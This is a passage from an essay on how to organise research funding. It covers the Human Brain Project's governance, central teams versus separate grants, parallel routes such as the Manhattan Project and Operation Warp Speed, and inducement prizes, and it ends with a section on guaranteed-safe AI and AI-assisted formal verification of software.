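Henry Markram was the Human Brain Project's leading scientist and had a great deal of control over how it ran. In a 2009 TED talk, he first promised a simulated brain within a decade. He planned to build it from the bottom up, by simulating cells and their connections in as much detail as possible. Many neuroscientists thought this premature, partly because nobody knew how to tell whether the simulation was right. The European Commission chose the project as one of its two flagship research efforts in January 2013.

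The dispute became public the next year, when the project's leaders dropped a cognition group from their plan for the second phase. That group started from behavior and worked down, so it was best placed within the project to question a simulation built from cells. In July 2014, scientists sent the Commission an open letter criticizing the project's narrow approach and management. They asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. About 800 people eventually signed the letter.

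The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a large German research center. His committee largely sided with the critics in its March 2015 report. It found that Markram chaired all the project's decision-making and management bodies and sat on advisory boards that he reported to. The star-scientist studies suggest that outsiders hesitate to challenge a star even without such an arrangement. Anyone inside the project who challenged Markram also risked losing funding.

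A larger board replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram had led, and cognitive research returned to the project. In 2016 the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts became scientific director. The project increasingly described itself as a builder of shared tools for brain research. By its end in 2023, these tools included the brain atlas, the EBRAINS data and computing platform, and computers with brain-inspired designs.

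Better governance probably made the tools more useful, but it could not save the original goal of a simulated brain. One case also doesn't show that the two jobs should always be separate. Admiral Hyman Rickover successfully controlled both the engineering and much of the management of the US Navy's first nuclear submarine. But his success was easy to test, because the reactor either drove the submarine or didn't. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider the BRAIN Initiative, an American program to understand the brain, a poor fit for the ARPA model because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand a brain. Markram's simulation had much the same problem. Without an agreed test that could show the project was failing, it took a public revolt to change its course.

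## One central team or many separate grants

The Human Brain Project spent €607 million under one plan. The same money could have paid for about 400 separate grants of €1.5 million each. Which use is better depends on the work that remains.

A central team is good at work that people can divide into parts. Someone decides early what each part must do and how it connects to the others, and then dozens of people can work at once. Central coordination matters more as the number of parts grows, because there are more connections to get right. Ten parts can have up to 45 connections between pairs. If separate groups build them and each connection has an independent 95% chance of fitting, everything has about a 10% chance of fitting at the first attempt. If a manager with authority over all ten groups can raise the chance for each connection to 99.9%, the overall chance is about 96%. A central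 team can also build shared tools that are too expensive for one laboratory, such as telescopes and large databases. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists such tools among the reasons for concentrating money.

Separate grants are better for finding out which idea is right. More groups try more ideas, and groups that use different methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose five laboratories each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single laboratory, if a flaw in a shared method leads them all to make the same errors.

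### A simple rule

Suppose a goal has ten routes and exactly one can work. A funder can pay for one central team, which takes the most promising route, or for ten small groups, which take one each. The chance that the most promising route is the right one is q. The chance of making the right route work is C for the central team and S for a small group.

The central team succeeds with probability q × C. The small groups succeed with probability S, because one of them is certain to be on the right route. The central team is therefore the better choice when

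q > S ÷ C

If C is 0.9 and S is 0.3, the funder should centralize when q, the chance that its best guess is right, is more than one in three. If the goal needs many parts that fit together, a small group is unlikely to finish alone, so S might be 0.05, and the funder should centralize when q is above about 0.06. But if one good laboratory could do the job almost as well as a large team, the funder should centralize only when it is nearly sure of the route.

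So a funder should centralize when the parts must fit together and the design is known, and split the money among separate groups when the main uncertainty is which idea is right. When a goal has many parts and no known design, neither option is attractive. With S at 0.05 and q at 0.1, for example, the central team has a 9% chance of success and the small groups have 5%. It probably makes more sense to spend a little on separate grants until somebody has a design worth building.

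### Do small teams produce more disruptive work?

The best-known evidence for small groups comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, who examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. (The version that Nature published in 2019 covers 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).) They used an index of whether a work displaces the research it builds on or extends it:

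D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

For a paper, F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1 for work that extends earlier research to +1 for work that displaces it.

As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, so it isn't only due to which scientists choose small teams.

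Critics think the index is at fault. Suppose a paper has an F of 60, a B of 20 and an R of 120, which gives a D of 0.2. If it had also cited a few very popular papers, R might rise to 720, which would lower D to 0.05 even if the paper's influence were the same. Larger teams cite more references, so the index can make them look less disruptive than they are. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles. After the adjustment, papers with 25 authors scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with 2.

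In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) studied 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed a new disruption index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. The mean score was 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. On six lists of recognized breakthroughs, a breakthrough outscored an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time on the new index, compared with 26 to 79% on the old one.

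Wu, the lead author of the original study, replied the same month with two colleagues. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) object that the new index rarely recognizes a famous paper as an extension of earlier work. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400, the score for that pair is (600 − 400) ÷ 1,000, or +0.2, even when every paper that cites the reference also cites the famous paper. Most papers also cite many obscure works, which raise their average score. The old index marks 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers as extensions, and the new one marks 106 of those 107 as disruptive.

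Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to produce the 5% of papers that most strongly extend earlier work. But large teams could be more common at both extremes, so this doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work. Whether larger teams produce more or less disruptive work is unsettled, and a funder shouldn't rely on either answer.

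Even a settled answer would be of little help in deciding how to organize a program, because a project with 500 scientists can publish papers with three authors each. Small grants may also fail to produce disruptive work. In the original study, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may be responsible, or that a funded proposal commits a small team to its plan.

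### Impact per dollar

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder gets more from a few large grants or many small ones. They followed 374 Canadian researchers in three fields who won operating grants in 2002, and fitted the equation

impact = a × funding^b

If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles its impact. If b is below 1, two half-size grants achieve more in total than one full-size grant. The table converts the estimates of b into the expected gain from doubling a grant.

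| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations of the best paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Only one figure exceeds 100%, and the difference could be due to chance. Two researchers who each received half the money also produced 20% more highly cited papers together than one who received all of it. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers. Those whose grants later grew did not, on average, have more impact afterwards.

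These were modest grants to individual professors, and they weren't assigned at random. The results suggest that giving a successful professor twice as much for the same kind of work is usually poor value. They don't apply to goals that are out of reach with a small grant, such as building a telescope, where half the money may produce nothing. Fortin and Currie don't dispute the impact of projects such as the Human Genome Project.

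### Errors that spread through a community

The claim that separate groups make different errors has some support from biomedicine. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene against a large, independent set of experiments run by robots. Claims that rested mostly on one paper matched the experimental results 19% more often than chance, while those with strong support, from about seven papers on average, matched them 45.5% more often than chance.

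They then took 2,493 claims supported by several papers and measured how much a few authors dominated the research on each. The odds of a match were 64% lower for claims from the most centralized communities than for claims from the least centralized. If a claim from the least centralized community had a 75% chance of matching, the same claim from the most centralized one would have about a 52% chance. A widely supported claim that only a centralized community had studied was about as reliable as a claim from a single paper.

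Papers with an author in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from scientists repeating their own mistakes. But the study is observational, and topics dominated by a few people may differ in other ways. "Centralized" here also means that the same authors keep reappearing, not that they share a manager. A central program could reduce repeated mistakes by paying outsiders to check its main results with other methods.

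### The mouse brain atlas

In 2003 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, committed $100 million to found the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Its first project was to map where each gene is active in the mouse brain, which the institute expected to take about five years.

A biologist can find out where a gene is active in a mouse brain by freezing the brain, cutting it into very thin slices and applying a probe that marks the cells using that gene. The traditional procedure had some twenty steps and went wrong easily. *A Golden Age of Brain Exploration* (Gewin, 2005) reports that Gregor Eichele, at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, had already automated it. The Allen Institute therefore started with a working method and had to repeat it for some 20,000 genes.

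The results also had to fit together. A slice cut at a slightly wrong angle is hard to place in a three-dimensional map, and mice of different ages or strains can have different patterns of gene activity. The institute used 56-day-old mice from one inbred strain and aligned all the images to one reference brain. Hundreds of separate laboratories would probably have chosen different mice and procedures, and somebody would have had to reconcile their results.

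The Allen Institute announced the finished atlas, with more than 21,000 genes, in September 2006. According to Drug Discovery News, a team of more than 80 spent three years on it and processed over 250,000 slides, and the project cost $41 million. That is about $2,000 per gene. (The $100 million was for the whole institute.) The institute had planned to start releasing data in the first quarter of 2004, but the first 2,000 genes didn't go online until that December. Before the atlas was finished, about 250 scientists were already using it on a typical working day. The Stanford neurobiologist Ben Barres said it had saved his laboratory years of work, maybe decades.

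The same organization found the human brain much harder and had to redevelop nearly every piece of technology, according to Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science* (2012). Half a human brain is far too big for a standard microscope slide. Good tissue is also scarce, so the institute couldn't use up a brain on a few genes at a time. The atlas shows what a central team can do with a known method, but it is weak evidence that such a team would have invented it.

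### Focused research organizations

Few institutions are set up to do this kind of work. A university laboratory depends on students who need papers of their own, and a company has little reason to build something it will give away. In 2020 Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the focused research organization (FRO) to fill the gap, as they recall in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists. An FRO has one technical goal, a limited life and a full-time staff paid to produce a public good, such as a tool or dataset that other scientists can use.

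Marblestone co-founded a nonprofit, Convergent Research, to launch them. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe the usual size as 10 to 30 people and $20 to $50 million over three to seven years. They list nine FROs, including these six:

| Organization | Goal | Result by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared | Make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in single cells | Analyzes over 27 times as many samples at once |
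| E11 Bio | Make it 100 times cheaper to map brain wiring | A new method for tracing neurons |
| EvE Bio | Map which human proteins each drug affects | The largest public dataset for approved drugs and human receptors |
| Lean FRO | Build tools for computer-checked mathematics | Leading mathematicians and AI developers use its software |
| Forest Neurotech | Read and alter brain activity with ultrasound | First images of human brain activity from an ultrasound chip |
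| Dragonfly | Build a telescope to map very faint matter | A working prototype |

The datasets and software already have outside users, but the instrument projects are still some way from their goals. E11 Bio has released its method after only a pilot in one region of the mouse brain (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*). Lean existed before its FRO, so the FRO deserves only part of the credit. The list also comes from the people who launched these organizations, and nobody has compared these organizations with similar projects funded in other ways.

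Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that they first copied DARPA's fixed numerical milestones but couldn't predict the right ones years ahead. Teams now keep the final goal and revise the nearer targets several times a year, and at a few points they may have to abandon the project. This is sensible for work that includes some discovery, though outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a team is on schedule.

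Governments have begun to copy the model. In Britain, ARIA and Convergent received nearly 100 applications for a training program and chose five teams. In April 2026, Convergent Research (2026) announced the first two organizations from the program: Meridial, which will map connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, which works on ecological data. In December 2025, the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a program for independent teams working on problems that NSF thinks universities and companies can't easily solve. Tech Labs could spend up to $1 billion, and NSF reportedly planned to choose teams in the first half of 2026.

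The American version is much larger than the original. FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork* gives a figure of $10 to $50 million a year, while an FRO gets $20 to $50 million over its lifetime. More money will help teams that need expensive equipment, but it will also raise the cost of choosing the wrong goal.

### When a problem needs a Manhattan Project

People who want faster progress on a hard problem often call for "a Manhattan Project". The original had several advantages that most hard problems lack:

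- Physicists knew the main principle. They had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and soon found that each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms.
- The goal needed factories, reactors and a bomb design that had to fit together.
- Everyone would know whether the bomb worked.
- One person, General Leslie Groves, could settle disputes and move people and money between sites.
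- The government considered the goal urgent enough to pay for competing methods at once.

Some extremely hard problems don't suit a central team. The search for an HIV vaccine, for example, has a clear test and plenty of money but still no design to build. Large projects in biology have also tended to be networks built around shared information technology, which *Big Biology* contrasts with the centralized projects of physics.

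The bomb project started out decentralized. The US government's first payment, in 1940, was $6,000 for Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to buy materials for experiments at Columbia University. Several universities then worked on separate contracts for two years before the Army took over.

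## Parallel approaches, competition and prizes

The Manhattan Project paid for competing methods because nobody could tell in 1942 which would work. Funding several methods can cost less than funding a single one that fails, though it always costs more than funding only the one that works.

### Nelson's case for several early routes

Richard Nelson, the economist who later wrote *The Moon and the Ghetto*, worked out the argument at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), which led to a journal article in 1961, he proposed that the US Air Force run parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of development and drop the weaker ones as it learned more.

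Suppose an agency needs a new radar and has several possible designs. Each design needs a $5 million preliminary stage, which reveals whether the rest of the work will cost $60 million or $140 million. The two are equally likely, and the agency has time for only one round of preliminary work. It then develops the cheapest design it has found:

| Designs started | Preliminary work ($ million) | Average cost of the rest ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
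|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| 4 | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| 5 | 25 | 62.5 | 87.5 |

Most of the saving comes from the second and third designs. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND researchers also found that the benefit of extra routes falls quickly beyond three or four. If the preliminary stage cost $40 million, one design would cost $140 million and two would cost $160 million, so the agency should pick one. Nelson thought parallel work made most sense when the advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

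Extra routes also raise the chance that anything works at all. If each of n independent routes has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Five routes with a 20% chance each therefore have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. A funder who tries them one after another has the same 67% chance and can stop at the first success. If each route costs $10 million and takes two years, trying them in turn costs about $34 million on average but can take ten years. Running all five at once costs $50 million and takes two years. Nelson recommended parallel work when there was too little time to try the alternatives in turn. When there was plenty of time, he preferred to do more background research before starting development.

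### Routes that fail together

The formula is badly wrong if the routes depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the assumption is false and no route can work. If it is true, each route works half the time. Each route still has a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5), so someone who examined them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^n):

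| Routes | Independent | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

No number of routes can raise the chance above 40%. A field with ten busy teams may therefore have made only one big bet.

Once four such routes are under way, a fifth adds about 1 percentage point. A route that doesn't need the assumption would add more, even with only a 3% chance of working. With a 20% chance, like the others, it would raise the total chance of success from 37.5% to 50%. So a funder should be willing to back an outsider's idea even if it looks clearly worse than a fifth version of the popular one.

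The funder can also test the shared assumption before paying for all the routes. It could find this assumption by asking each team separately what has to be true for its approach to work, then looking for answers that every team gives. This can miss an assumption that nobody in the field thinks to question, so it is worth asking a critic too.

### Two materials and two bomb designs

The Manhattan Project's main routes to a bomb had different weaknesses. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors produce. Physicists knew uranium fairly well but found it extremely hard to separate out the uranium-235. Plutonium was easier to separate, but they knew almost nothing about it. Both routes needed a chain reaction, and Enrico Fermi's team produced one in December 1942, before the project had spent most of its money.

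In 1942, five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb looked equally promising, and the chemist James Conant warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". That October, General Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for one bomb. They said they were probably right to within a factor of ten, and Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

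At first the leaders treated the methods as competitors. They built an electromagnetic plant and a gaseous diffusion plant to enrich uranium, but by spring 1944 neither process was enriching it enough. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had rejected at the start and the Navy had continued to study. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its product as their raw material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By spring 1945 the managers had decided to run the three processes in sequence.

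Lenfle argues that Nelson and later writers overlooked this possibility because they imagined a manager choosing one winner from a fixed list. A manager can also add a route late, move people between routes or combine them. Combining them was unusually easy here because every plant took in uranium and enriched it slightly.

Los Alamos couldn't combine its bomb designs in this way, so the second one served as a backup. The laboratory gave priority to a gun that fired one piece of material into another, while a small group studied implosion, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium. When measurements in 1944 showed that reactor plutonium was unsuitable for the gun, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, building on the small group's work. He also closed the plutonium gun program in such a way that he could restart it within a month if the measurements proved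 wrong.

The gun design eventually worked with uranium, and the implosion design with plutonium. The case is good evidence that a backup can rescue a program, but not that backups are usually worth their cost.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Officials started with about 100 candidates and cut the list to 14, then to eight, according to WGCU (2021). The program's leaders, quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, wanted two candidates on each of four platforms, which are technologies that companies can adapt to make different vaccines.

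The government publicly backed seven candidates:

| Company | Platform | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Carrier virus that can't multiply | Authorized February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Carrier virus that can't multiply | Never authorized, but widely used elsewhere |
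| Novavax | Purified protein | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Purified protein | Never authorized |
| Merck/IAVI | Carrier virus that can multiply | Abandoned January 2021 |

U.S. Pharmacist reported the first three authorizations and Merck's withdrawal, and Buntz (2022), in *Novavax COVID-19 vaccine wins belated U.S. authorization*, reported the fourth.

Merck's early exit fits Nelson's idea, since the government had committed only about $38 million to that candidate. But officials kept funding most of the other candidates well past the cheap stage. They paid for mass production during the trials, which the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* describes as "at-risk" spending because the vaccines might not have worked. Novavax got $1.6 billion in July 2020, but its vaccine reached the market so late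 that there was already a glut of doses, according to Fortune (2022).

The expense is easier to defend given the cost of delay. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that about $13 billion had been committed by the end of 2020. The US economy produces well over $1.5 trillion a month, so the program paid for itself if it brought a vaccine one month sooner and that raised the month's output by 1%, or more than $15 billion.

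Using several platforms protected the program against the risk that one would prove unsafe or hard to manufacture. However, all six candidates that GAO examined aimed to teach the immune system to recognize the virus's spike protein, so all would have failed if immunity to the spike hadn't protected people. It did, and the first two vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. Sharing a target became a problem later, when variants with altered spikes spread. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* reports that the mRNA vaccines were 84 to 86% effective at preventing hospitalization in studies from 2020 to 2022. Protection declined with time and new variants, though it remained at 50 to 80%.

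The companies also needed many of the same supplies. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that normally arrived within a week. By the end of January 2021, the two companies with authorized vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. Extra vaccine candidates can't relieve a shortage like this, and they may make it worse.

Nobody knows how much of the success came from backing so many candidates. Pfizer refused development money and asked only for a guaranteed market, so it might have produced its vaccine without the rest of the portfolio.

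### Paying only for success

Pfizer's arrangement resembled an inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for whoever first meets a stated test. Unlike a grant, a prize leaves competitors to pay for their own failed attempts. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million that the X Prize Foundation awarded in 2004 for a private flight to the edge of space. Because they spent more than ten times the prize, most teams must have wanted something else as well, such as publicity or a future business.

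A prize also saves the funder from choosing the right person. In 1418 the builders of Florence's cathedral held an open contest for its dome, and Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, won.

But entrants have to raise money long before they can win a prize. In 2007 Google and the X Prize Foundation offered $30 million in prizes for landing a privately funded robot on the Moon, moving it 500 meters and sending back video. The test was clear, and the organizers extended the deadline several times, but the contest ended in 2018 without a winner. The remaining teams had struggled to raise enough money, and none could launch in time. One of them, Israel's SpaceIL, crashed on the Moon a year later.

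An unclear test causes a different problem, because a dispute over whether someone has won gives other inventors good reason to doubt the next prize. In 1714 Britain offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem with a clock in the 1750s, but he argued with the judges over the conditions until 1773 and even then received only part of the money.

### A century of farm machinery

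Brunt and colleagues studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools and won 1,986 awards. The society's engineers tested the entries, in some cases on working farms. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn because no entry was good enough. They kept the competition open, and an improved American machine won the next year.

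Prizes might appear to cause inventions simply because organizers offer them in fields that are already advancing. From 1856 to 1872, however, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule it had fixed in advance. Brunt and colleagues used this period to check whether British patents in each field rose when its turn came:

| Change in the prizes | Change in patents |
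|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 12 to 16% more |

One more medal was also associated with an 18% rise in patents that owners later paid £50 to renew, though this estimate weakened after adjustment for prize money. Over the full century, neither prize money nor medals had a detectable effect on the number of patents.

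The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, so the gold medal estimates are based on few cases. Some inventors may also have patented ideas they would otherwise have kept secret, or delayed an invention until the contests covered its field. Patents by people who never entered the contests also rose, perhaps because they learned from the prizes what farmers needed.

The typical prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine. Winning mattered because it was good advertising, which probably explains why medals worked better than money. Medals would be a weaker incentive in a field where winners have nothing to sell.

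Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found much less reason for optimism about the prizes of another society, the Royal Society of Arts. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, so the rules may account for much of the difference. Khan also warns, in *Inventing Prizes*, that the cases people usually cite, including the longitude prize, may be misleading.

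### How many competitors to admit

More entrants in a contest means more attempts, but each entrant has less chance of winning and so less reason to work hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems in 75 minutes. The site assigns entrants to virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and every room in a division gets the same problems. Some people sign up but don't appear, so the number of rivals each competitor faces varies by chance.

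The sample covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, each of them one room working on one problem. After adjusting for the entrants' skill, Boudreau and colleagues found that each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical 283. The effect on the best score in the room depended on the problem:

- On problems from a single area of knowledge, which usually have a standard solution, each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points.
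- On problems that combined several areas, each extra rival raised it by about 2.2 points.

Extra attempts at a problem are more valuable when few people solve it. One problem, which drew on a single area, asked how far a stack of playing cards could extend over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. Another problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

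The 2.2-point gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of problem is stronger. Boudreau and colleagues also inferred effort from scores. Most importantly, a programmer who loses has wasted just over an hour. In a contest that takes years, a large number of rivals could deter the best teams from entering.

### When duplication is waste

A prize can attract too many teams even when extra attempts help. Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to society, a funder offers the full amount as a prize, and each independent attempt costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of working. If several teams succeed, one of them wins at random. The fourth team adds just over $1 million in expected value, but the fifth adds only about $0.8 million, so society does best with four.

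Teams will keep entering after that, because each considers its own chance of winning but not how its entry lowers everyone else's. With eight teams, each can still expect about $1.04 million, but the net benefit to society has fallen from $1.9 million to $0.3 million. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a more general model in which competition can produce excessive duplication in this way, even though uncertainty justifies some duplication. The organizer of a prize may not notice the excess, because the losing teams pay for their own work.

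Funding several routes to the same goal is worthwhile insurance when the routes can fail for different reasons and a delay would cost more than the extra routes. It is wasteful when a second team repeats work that nobody doubts, or when new teams can start only by hiring the few specialists the first team needs.

Funding parallel approaches as insurance against one failing also becomes less valuable as results come in. A funder who never closes the weaker approaches eventually has several underfunded programs, and closing them gets harder once each has its own staff and supporters.

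## Guaranteed-safe AI rated on these features

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them and paying people to attack them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that dangerous AI systems need stronger evidence, in the form of a quantitative safety guarantee. This might be a proof that the system never breaks a rule, or an upper limit on the chance that it does.

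Guaranteed-safe AI has two goals, which are at very different stages. One is verified software and hardware. The other is real-world guarantees, which would cover how an AI system affects people and their surroundings.

### A power grid as an example

Suppose a neural network controls the backup power on Britain's grid. The grid's frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz, and it falls when people use more electricity than the power stations supply. A simplified guarantee has three parts:

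- The world model describes how the frequency changes. If x is its distance from 50 hertz, then each second the new x equals the old x, plus the controller's correction, plus a disturbance. The model allows any disturbance between −0.1 and +0.1.
- The safety specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and +0.5, which are Britain's normal legal limits.
- The verifier has to show that, from any x in that range, the controller's correction alone brings x to between −0.4 and +0.4.

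Even the worst disturbance then leaves x within the limits, so the same argument applies to every later second. Because the verifier can't try every possible frequency, it divides the range into small intervals and calculates the largest and smallest correction the network could make in each. If the network would turn an x of 0.3 into 0.45, the proof fails, because a disturbance of 0.1 would push x to 0.55.

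A real grid has too many interacting parts for such a simple calculation. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research program, suggests having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns the grid a number that keeps falling until the grid settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. A monitor would also compare the real grid with the model and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two didn't match.

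The guarantee holds only while the world model is right. In August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and a wind farm and a gas plant disconnected almost at once. The operator had enough backup for the largest single loss it planned for, but not for both. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A safety proof that assumed no larger loss would have been valid, but it wouldn't have prevented the power cuts.

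Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world guarantee of only

(1 − ε)^n

With one-second steps and an ε of one in a billion, the guarantee for a year is about 97%. With an ε of one in ten million, it is about 4%. These are minimums, so the grid might do much better.

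### How much the model and specification must cover

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect |
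| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognize some concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety |
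| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation |

A limit on frequency is a level 3 specification, and engineers routinely write rules like it. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalize. Whether advice harms anyone depends on who follows it and how, so the world model would have to include a great deal about people. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking that would require finding out what a neural network believes.

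A safety proof doesn't always require people to be predictable. The grid model sets limits on the disturbance, and the proof must hold for everything within them, so the model doesn't have to predict the disturbance itself. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behavior the same way. This should work well for electricity demand, which has physical limits, but it works badly for a chatbot, because if the model puts no limits on what a user might do with an answer, very few useful answers can be proved harmless.

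### What AI-written proofs have covered

Verified software existed long before language models, but it took a great deal of work to produce. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In DARPA's HACMS program, systems built with seL4 and other verified parts, including a helicopter that carries a crew, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers.

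This kind of work now takes much less effort with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

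These libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, under these conditions:

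- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread and contains all the code it needs.
- It runs on a RISC-V chip under Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and all of these behave as the researchers modeled them.

The proofs don't cover code that the tests never reach, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash. For example, a calculator that answered 7 to every question could pass. Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first, so anyone still running an old version doesn't get the guarantee.

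The comparison with seL4 therefore exaggerates the progress somewhat. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that it doesn't crash. Still, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, some 900 times as many as for seL4, and hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. In a result more like seL4's, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard.

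Most PCs and servers use x86 chips rather than RISC-V, and x86 is notably harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance.

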